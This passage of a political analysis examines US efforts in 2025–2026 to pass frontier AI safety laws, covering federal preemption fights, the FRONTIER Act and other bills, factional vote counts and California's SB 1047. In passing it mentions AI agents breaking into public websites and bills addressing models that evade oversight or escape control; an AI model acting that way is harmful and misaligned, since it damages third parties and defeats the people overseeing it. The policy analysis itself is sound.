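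By June the administration was offering to support three measures if Congress blocked state AI laws: the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification rule and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns digital copies of people's voices and likenesses (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). These were close to the protections Blackburn had asked for a year earlier. Free speech groups objected to the deal.

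The offer shows a weakness in relying on dissenters to protect safety laws. Blackburn's group was large enough to stop the moratorium partly because its members opposed it for different reasons. Party leaders may need to satisfy only one or two of them to regain a majority. A deal that protected children and musicians could win those votes while overriding state rules on catastrophic risk, which hardly featured in the dissenters' demands.

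No such deal had become law by the end of November 2026. Republicans control both chambers until January, so their leaders could still try to add preemption to the 2027 defence bill during the post-election session. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Republican leaders would again need seven Democratic senators to end debate.

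### When Republican dissent was necessary

The split among Republicans mattered most when the rules let their party act alone. The table compares the four attempts, assuming every senator votes.

| Attempt | What opponents needed to stop it | Could 47 Democratic senators do this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | 51 votes to remove it | No, they needed four Republicans |
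| Preemption in the 2025 defence bill | 41 senators unwilling to end debate | Yes, if they were willing to delay the whole bill |
| Executive order of December 2025 | A court ruling, or a new law with enough votes to override a veto | No |
| A preemption law on the White House's 2026 terms | 41 senators unwilling to end debate | Yes |

A united Republican Party could have kept Cruz's provision by 53 votes to 47, so the party's split probably prevented a rollback in July 2025. The benefit to frontier safety was less certain, because no state yet had a frontier safety law in force. The vote let states pass such laws without losing federal money, but some large states might have refused the money and passed them anyway.

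The same dissenters had no comparable power over the executive order. To reverse it against Trump's wishes, Congress would have to override a veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate if all members vote. The 47 Democrats and the five Republicans most clearly opposed to the moratorium make 52. The 99 votes against the moratorium in July 2025 don't show how many senators would oppose the president, because most Republicans joined only after the ban was lost.

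This result partly supports Tsebelis, because a faction whose votes were necessary protected the status quo. But the faction succeeded by joining the opposition, which the cross-party argument would also predict. The executive order supports the third view, that stalemate in Congress offers limited protection when a president can act alone. The extent of that protection depends largely on the courts, which have not yet decided whether the order's legal theories can displace a state AI law.

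From January 2027, Democrats will be able to block preemption in either chamber without Republican help if they stay united, but they may not want to block every version. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, now favours "floor preemption", which would leave state laws in force if they were stricter than the federal rules. Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law was stricter. The answer could matter as much to California or New York as the wording of the federal duties.

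## Can dissenters pass a law? Frontier AI bills in the US Congress

Four Republican senators and a united Democratic Party were enough to remove the ban on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill. A new frontier AI safety law would have needed 13 Republicans in the same Senate, because ending debate takes 60 votes and there were only 47 Democrats. It would also have needed a House vote, which Speaker Mike Johnson could refuse to hold, and a president willing to sign it. Several Republicans sponsored safety bills in 2025 and 2026, mostly with Democrats, but none of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

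### The four main bills

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the oldest of the four in September 2025. Under their bill, the Energy Department would test advanced AI models and estimate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan went further in the 269-page draft they released in June 2026. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework stating whether their models could pose a "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to explain in the framework how they would handle safety incidents and the danger of a model evading oversight inside the company. Roll Call reported that violations could cost up to $1 million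 a day.

The draft would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. A guide from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put its proposed funding at $100 million a year, up from $15 million. But CAISI's standards would have been voluntary, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

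On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its main requirements are risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier requirements for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte stressed that the bill bases coverage on research spending so that small companies would avoid the paperwork.

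The two versions differed most on preemption. The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July bill displaced state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covered, and left states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. That was a large concession to people who cared about those subjects, but it did much less to protect state frontier safety laws, because they address catastrophic risk.

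John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz never published their bill. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that it would have required frontier developers to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would override state AI laws.

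The fourth bill came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main duties and powers | State laws | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Energy Department tests advanced models | No preemption reported | Introduced in the Senate |
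| FRONTIER Act, July version | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Frameworks, audits, incident reports | Displaces state rules on catastrophic risk | Sent to two House committees |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | Duty of care; federal power to block models | Overrides state AI laws | Unpublished draft |
| Lieu–Moran | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Kill switch; federal power to order shutdowns | No preemption reported | Introduced in the House |

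*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress on 4 December. Only the FRONTIER Act appears on both lists, and Trahan had rewritten it by then.

### What stopped each bill

The Obernolte–Trahan draft offered federal safety duties in return for preemption, roughly the exchange Leicht had recommended. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, labour and civil society groups opposed it. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn the minimum states had set into "a federal ceiling". A commission of House Democrats rejected the draft on the day it appeared.

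Republican leaders didn't adopt Obernolte's bill either. Steve Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to Energy and Commerce Committee chair Brett Guthrie for AI legislation. This was more a dispute about who would write the bill than a populist revolt. Obernolte and his Republican co-sponsors presented their bill as a way to protect innovation and were closer to the pro-industry faction than Hawley was.

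The July changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, now backed the bill. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes audits of frontier AI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. As of 9 September, the bill had not advanced since its referral to committee.

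Thune leads the Senate and Cruz chairs the committee responsible for AI, so their bill didn't face the usual problem of getting onto the agenda. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Klobuchar promised in July that she and Thune would advance it "immediately" after the August recess. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties hadn't agreed on a text and that the committee couldn't take up the bill until the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

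One reported cause was a dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary of a Punchbowl News report based on unnamed sources. If that is right, Anthropic wanted the bill to be stricter on disclosure and weaker on enforcement. Because a company has no vote, its objections could delay the bill only if one of the negotiators shared them or wanted its support.

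The position of Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, is better documented. Roll Call reported that she opposed both a light-touch approach and preemption by a weak federal standard. Thune's bill would have needed seven Democratic votes even if all 53 Republicans had supported it, so the disagreement that stopped it was mainly between the parties.

The other sponsors had no control over the agenda. Hawley and Blumenthal could only ask leaders for a vote, which they did in a letter described in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that he would seek unanimous consent for his own bill, which required a kill switch controlled by companies. Unanimous consent passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Republican senators blocked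 two attempts to fast-track safety bills that month, according to the September roundup by Lau and colleagues. This is direct evidence of disagreement among Republicans, but it doesn't show how many were opposed, since one objection is enough.

Time was also short. The House was in recess for six weeks that autumn, until after Election Day, and a discharge petition on the FRONTIER Act would have taken at least 37 legislative days. The petition would also have needed signatures from about six Republicans, even if every Democrat had signed, and many Democrats disliked the bill.

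Trump opposed such legislation. He called warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China. Even if every Democrat in that Congress had voted to override a veto, they would have needed 20 Republican senators and about 75 House Republicans to join them.

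Trump may have influenced the bills early on, although none got far enough for him to veto. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, judged in July that Cruz would probably need the administration's approval before he could confidently bring a package of AI bills to his committee. If Cruz waits for that approval, Trump can keep the package off the committee's agenda by withholding it.

Republican division explains little of this failure. If the party had united behind Trump, the bills would have had no Republican sponsors and still would not have become law. A party united behind Thune might have passed a modest law, but only after settling preemption with at least seven Democrats. The split did make bipartisan bills possible, but the dissenters lacked the numbers, the time or the control of the agenda to force a vote on them.

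Some of these problems predate Trump's return to office. In 2024 Cruz and a few other Republican senators kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills, Axios (2024) reported. One of the measures would have written the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, into law. It had broad bipartisan and industry support, but Cruz saw such measures as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. Two years later he was helping to write a stricter bill. His case suggests that a senator's position on AI safety can depend on which party would run the regulator.

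### Voluntary reviews in place of a law

In May 2026 the White House prepared an order asking developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for 90 days before release. Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wouldn't put its lead at risk (Fortune, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

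Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It cut the review period to 30 days and encouraged companies to give some operators of critical infrastructure early access too (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The order created no licence or permit. It also didn't compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

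The pro-industry faction thus weakened the reviews without needing a vote in Congress. A populist faction could also lobby the president, but this time the technology leaders evidently had more influence.

Officials finished the testing framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). While the framework stayed secret, outsiders couldn't tell what the government tested for or what would happen if a model failed.

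Voluntary reviews can make a law seem unnecessary. Trump made a similar argument in September, writing that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Hawley instead told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally, but wanted a law to "firm it up". Work in the House also continued after the June order, with Obernolte and Trahan releasing their draft two days later.

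### September 2026 as a test of public alarm

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for national safety legislation and urged Congress to put "meaningful action over policy perfection". Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI called for slower development.

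Conditions strongly favored supporters of a law. Leading companies were asking for regulation, AI agents had recently broken into public websites, several bills existed at least in draft, and an election was less than two months away. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for slower AI development.

Some Republicans departed from Trump's position too. Basu reported that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him "we must slow down development". Thune said "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails on frontier models made sense to him, although he wanted a light touch. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted regulation to begin with the industry.

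Of these three, only Rogers asked for a slowdown. The others wanted rules that the pro-industry faction might accept. Kight and her colleagues found that the panic in Congress was mostly among Democrats. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their party hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September.

Sacks answered the companies by telling them to slow themselves down. He and other allies of Trump suspected that the leading developers wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. Yandle's findings about companies that profit from regulation give this suspicion some support. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so a voluntary pause is a poor substitute for a common rule. Bills that exempt small developers also give the largest companies less protection from new competitors than Sacks's argument implies.

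The House took no action. On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to its leaders (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Senators expected none of the bills from Kennedy, Hawley and Bernie Sanders to advance, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

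The White House responded with another executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September, the same day news of the stalled Senate talks broke. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. A White House AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

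By December the administration was asking for much more than it had in June. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and described the administration's current approach as, in effect, approving advanced models before release. Companies may therefore have faced stricter oversight in practice than some of the stalled bills would have required, but a president can relax such oversight without asking Congress.

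This sequence fits the third view best. Alarm changed what the executive did within weeks, while dissenting Republicans produced no law. It also fits Kingdon's warning that advocates need a proposal ready when a crisis comes, since the Thune bill had no agreed text in September and the FRONTIER Act hadn't had a committee vote. Still, three months interrupted by an election is a short period to judge from, and the alarm did affect what members of Congress proposed next.

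### Democrats as a divided coalition

Democrats disagreed about AI well before they won control of Congress. The commission led by Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer rejected Trahan's draft, saying the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and couldn't serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Lieu then told Roll Call that the commission spoke only for itself. The commission planned to give Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year, but in September Jeffries still cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

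The quarrel was most obviously about preemption, and Lieu said he agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent. The party's left had other aims. Sanders proposed a public wealth fund that would take a 50 per cent stake in major AI companies, with enough votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. He later called for a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

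Public ownership doesn't fit easily on a scale from weak to strict regulation. Trump, who opposed nearly all new rules, said in June that he would discuss government stakes with AI companies. He was closer to Sanders on public ownership than to many members of either party. A law that combined public ownership with safety duties might attract some populists but would probably lose Republicans like Obernolte.

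Trahan addressed the Democrats' main objection to the FRONTIER Act in November by revising it so that it would no longer displace stronger state laws. But the change may have lost the bill the support of its leading Republican, Obernolte. He wasn't formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan said they were still talking.

In the first days of December, Beyer, California Democrat Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. According to Hashim and his colleagues, none of the three would preempt stronger state laws.

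The bills differ on who tests the models and what standard applies. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations for testing. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

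The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim argued that this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's provisions wouldn't take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. At the pace of AI progress in 2026, developers could release several generations of models in that time.

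These differences look easier to settle than the June dispute over preemption, since one bill could combine outside auditors with government tests. Deciding who settles them may be harder. Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, wanted a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and Jeffries was reportedly open to it. LaCasse noted that Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI might be reluctant to support it. The House had sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, so two chairs could delay it even without a select committee.

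### The votes a law would need in 2027

Pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44. In the House, the NBC News estimate that Stevenson cited gives them 259 seats to 176. If *D* is the number of Democrats in a chamber, *d* the number who refuse to support a bill and *T* the threshold, then the number of Republican votes it needs is

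*T* − (*D* − *d*),

or none if the result is zero or less. The table assumes that every member votes. Its last column supposes that five Democratic senators and 20 Democratic representatives defect.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if Democrats are united | Republicans needed with Democratic defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 9 |
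| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 51 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 16 |

Democratic leaders will be able to bring a safety bill to the House floor and pass it without Republican help. Ending debate in the Senate would take four Republicans. Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy have all worked on frontier bills, but they don't support the same one. The Thune and Cruz draft would override state laws, whereas the three Democratic-led bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

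An override is much harder. Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin, Moran and Maloy have sponsored frontier safety bills or drafts in the House. Even if all five return in January and agree on one text, they will be 26 votes short.

Trump might not veto every safety bill. He signed the Epstein bill once opposition had become futile, and by December his administration was demanding outside audits. But he has insisted that he alone should regulate AI, so he might reject even a law that only made his own policy permanent. Democrats could make a veto politically harder by adding safety duties to the annual defence authorisation bill. Trump vetoed one such bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.

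## Do populist factions want frontier safety rules or something else?

Overriding a veto of a frontier AI safety law in 2027 will take dozens of Republican votes, and populists are obvious candidates to provide them. But people who distrust AI companies often have other priorities, such as protection for children and artists, secure jobs, cheaper electricity or public ownership. Congress could grant all of these without requiring anyone to test a model for catastrophic risks.

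The earlier examples put the populist faction at 7 on a single scale of AI rules. Suppose instead populists are at 7 on chatbots for children but only at 2 on catastrophic risk, where existing law stands at 1. They would reject any frontier bill stricter than 3, just as the pro-industry faction does. An opposition party at 8 could count on their votes for a strict child-safety law, but the coalition's split would do little to help frontier safety legislation pass.

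### What Hawley, Bannon and Sanders have asked for

Josh Hawley's demands come closer to frontier safety than those of most Republican populists. In Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, he complained that AI corporations "do whatever they want" and said he worried about workers, property rights and chatbots that tell children how to kill themselves. He co-sponsored a bill by Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin to make AI companies liable under product safety law. His testing bill with Blumenthal covers incidents that include loss of control, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Safety advocates and critics of big business can therefore support the same tests for different reasons.

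The week the Senate's frontier talks stalled, Hawley called for safety legislation at a hearing on rogue AI. He wanted companies to be liable for harm their models cause, and Democrats praised him, according to a Politico report relayed in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm it expects to pay for, but that reason is weakest for the largest harms, because a catastrophe could cost more than any company is worth. A general liability law might make developers more careful, but it falls outside the definition of a frontier safety law.

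Steve Bannon made his clearest demand on frontier models by signing a joint statement on testing. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, has gone much further by proposing a ban on superintelligence, which would restrict the leading developers more than any testing bill. The effect of his public wealth fund on safety is harder to predict, because a government that owned half of an AI company would profit from releasing the models it was supposed to restrict.

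### Blackburn's national framework

Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind preceded the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium, wrote the most detailed populist proposal. In December 2025 she promised to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Her outline would also have required large frontier developers to adopt protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. Under her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, their employees could have reported critical safety incidents anonymously.

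Another section, worded very similarly to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, would have required the Energy Department to evaluate advanced systems. Developers could not have deployed a system until they had complied with the programme. But according to the summary, complying meant taking part and handing over information on request, so a developer could apparently have released a model that did badly in the tests.

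The outline would also have displaced state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Like the FRONTIER Act seven months later, it combined a new federal safety law with a rollback of state ones.

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a full draft of nearly 300 pages in March 2026 (Roll Call, *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, 2026). It included provisions for quarterly company reports on layoffs caused by AI and agreements to protect consumers from higher electricity prices near data centres (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also kept the Energy Department tests, which would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the most powerful models exceed (Fox Rothschild, *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future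 US AI Regulation*, 2026).

The summary that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published with the March draft no longer included the protocols for catastrophic risk, the reports to Homeland Security, or the clause displacing state laws on catastrophic risk. The proposal had become weaker as a federal safety law, but it may also have become less likely to displace state safety laws.

By June, Blackburn was leading the talks with the White House on a much smaller package that would trade preemption for child-safety and likeness laws. Neither Axios' *Scoop* (2026) nor Mitchell's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* (2026) mentioned a duty on frontier developers in the package.

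| Version | Duties on frontier developers | Effect on state frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 outline | Catastrophic-risk protocols, regular reports, Energy Department tests | Displaces them |
| March 2026 draft | Energy Department tests | None mentioned in the summary |
| June 2026 package | None reported | Probably none, if preemption stayed narrow |

Blackburn's original programme included frontier provisions, but they were dropped as she got closer to a deal. The reason is unclear. Blackburn may have cared less about catastrophic risk than about children and musicians, or the White House may have rejected new duties on developers.

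The danger to state frontier laws depended on the scope of the preemption. Blackburn said it would cover only matters related to the child-safety bills, which would have left state rules on catastrophic risk in place. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that some White House officials wanted far broader preemption. His group would oppose any bill that displaced more state law than it replaced with federal protections. Populists who insist on that principle to protect children also protect state frontier laws, even if that isn't their goal.

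IAPP reported that Trump met Blackburn and Cruz on 20 July but did not endorse the package. House Republicans had their own child-safety bill, which lacked the duty of care in the Senate's version. That duty would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. The Senate's draft frontier bill also used the term "duty of care", but there it meant a duty to design AI models with the aim of preventing catastrophes.

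### Chatbots and committee time

Bills to protect children from chatbots got further in the Senate than any frontier bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed Hawley's GUARD Act, which covers companion chatbots, on 30 April 2026, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. The Senate had not scheduled a floor vote by early May (PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026)). According to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, Blackburn's national framework had borrowed its chatbot provisions from the GUARD Act, which relies heavily on age verification. In June, conservative groups were lobbying her to add the GUARD Act to her smaller package.

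Cruz wrote a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. It relies more on parents, who would have to consent to a child's account and could supervise its use. Companies would have to apply their strongest safety settings to minors by default and refer suicidal children to crisis services, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. Committee staff told Axios that they wanted a law that courts would not strike down on free speech grounds (*Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*).

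The Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act and the Kids Online Safety Act by voice vote on 5 August, along with bills on children's privacy and AI toys (Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). The package did not include preemption, according to AASA's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids’ Online Safety Legislation*. Neither chatbot bill would require testing for catastrophic risks, based on how their supporters describe them. A pro-industry senator can therefore offer populists something on chatbots without conceding anything on the most advanced models.

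Child safety may also have taken time from frontier legislation. On 21 July the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year. Stan reported that Cruz cancelled a markup, where a committee amends and votes on bills, because he wanted to focus on child safety before the August recess. But Cruz's frontier bill with Thune and Klobuchar still had no agreed text in September, so the committee could hardly have passed it in July.

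Bills that left out catastrophic risk didn't always succeed either. The NO FAKES Act cleared the Judiciary Committee on 18 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). But Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that on 30 September Cruz alone blocked a Blackburn bill that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in 2024 but did not pass the House.

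### Voters and campaign money

Republicans had electoral reasons to put children first. One conservative leader told Mitchell that the June package was the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of the populist revolt against AI. A Cygnal poll found that 81 per cent of Americans supported age verification for pornography sites and 83 per cent supported it for app stores. The American Principles Project, one of the groups the White House briefed on the package, commissioned the poll. Mitchell did not report its date, sample size or exact questions, or separate results for Republicans and Democrats. The figures may explain why politicians in both parties like these bills, but they do not show whether voters want tests for biological weapons risks.

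The AI industry's campaign money was more directly about frontier rules. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* reports that AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-June 2026. Leading the Future, which opposes policies it believes "stifle innovation", spent $23.5 million of that. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. PACs affiliated with its rival, Public First, had spent $16.6 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit that opposes blocking state laws without adequate federal safeguards.

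Leading the Future still had plenty to spend. Michigan Public reported that it had raised more than $75 million. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) had earlier put the total at more than $100 million, which may include pledges.

More than $15 million, about a third of the June total, went into the Manhattan Democratic primary in which Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of New York's frontier safety law, was running. The industry's attacks had at first helped Bores, but a contest between Democrats in a safe seat provides little evidence about whether money can influence Republican populists.

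Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, expected the winning side to use its victories to threaten other candidates. Money could then change how a faction behaves even if it changed who holds only a few seats. None of the four main frontier bills reached a floor vote in 2026, so there are no floor votes to check for this effect.

### Allies with different priorities

On the optimistic view, populist demands create a general coalition for regulation, and safety rules can pass as part of a larger bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft gives this view some support. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network praised it for preparing for "AI systems of unprecedented scope and capability", and another supporter singled out its provisions on model evaluation. Both endorsements come from *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, which her office compiled to promote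 the bill, so it leaves out critics.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, has worked on both children's online safety and frontier AI, but has supported different roles for the states in each. She leads House work on children's online safety, and told The Daily Signal that she wanted federal law on it to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" so that states could go further. The FRONTIER Act, which she co-sponsored in July, would have stopped states from going further on catastrophic risk.

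The new bills described in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggest that Senate Republicans were more willing to regulate chatbots than frontier models. Republicans co-sponsored bills to protect children and older people from chatbots, but Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had no co-sponsor when he introduced his bill on testing frontier models. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who also campaigns for age verification, joined Adam Schiff on a bill about how antitrust law applies when companies share information about frontier risks.

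What happened to Blackburn's proposal fits the pessimistic reading that populist demands use up time and leave catastrophic risk aside. The evidence that these demands prevented a frontier safety law in 2026 is much weaker, since the frontier bills had other problems and Trump opposed them. Both readings depend heavily on a handful of politicians. Blackburn's negotiations are a single case, and she was bargaining with a White House that opposed regulation.

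Democrats will be able to write their own bill in 2027 and could include both child protection and frontier testing in it. Hawley has already supported both, and Politico expected him to help draft AI legislation whichever party won the midterms. But he is one senator, and if other populists prefer the child-safety half, they can ask for a separate vote on it.

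## State governments under one party

By early December 2026, three states (California, New York and Illinois) had passed frontier AI safety laws, while Congress had passed none. Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three. None of those chambers has an equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold, so when a safety bill fails or is weakened there, the reason is usually opposition within the governing party. Republicans have the same control in Utah and Florida, where two prominent AI bills failed in 2026.

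A governor can veto bills, much as the president can, and overriding a veto in California or New York takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. When one party holds the governorship and both chambers, a veto is also a dispute within the governing coalition.

### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm. Before the final votes, Wiener dropped a proposed state division to supervise developers and a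 requirement that they certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

California's Senate passed an early version of the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). On 28 August the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16, with 15 not voting, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists names but not parties. Seven of the 16 who voted no were Democrats: Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Two Republicans voted yes. Democratic dissent in the Assembly was too small to stop the bill, which needed 41 votes in the 80-seat chamber.

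Eight California Democrats in the US House, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). They thought that methods for managing AI risks were still too immature and that the bill neglected existing harms such as deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi also spoke against the bill, according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED.

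Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He also mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies.

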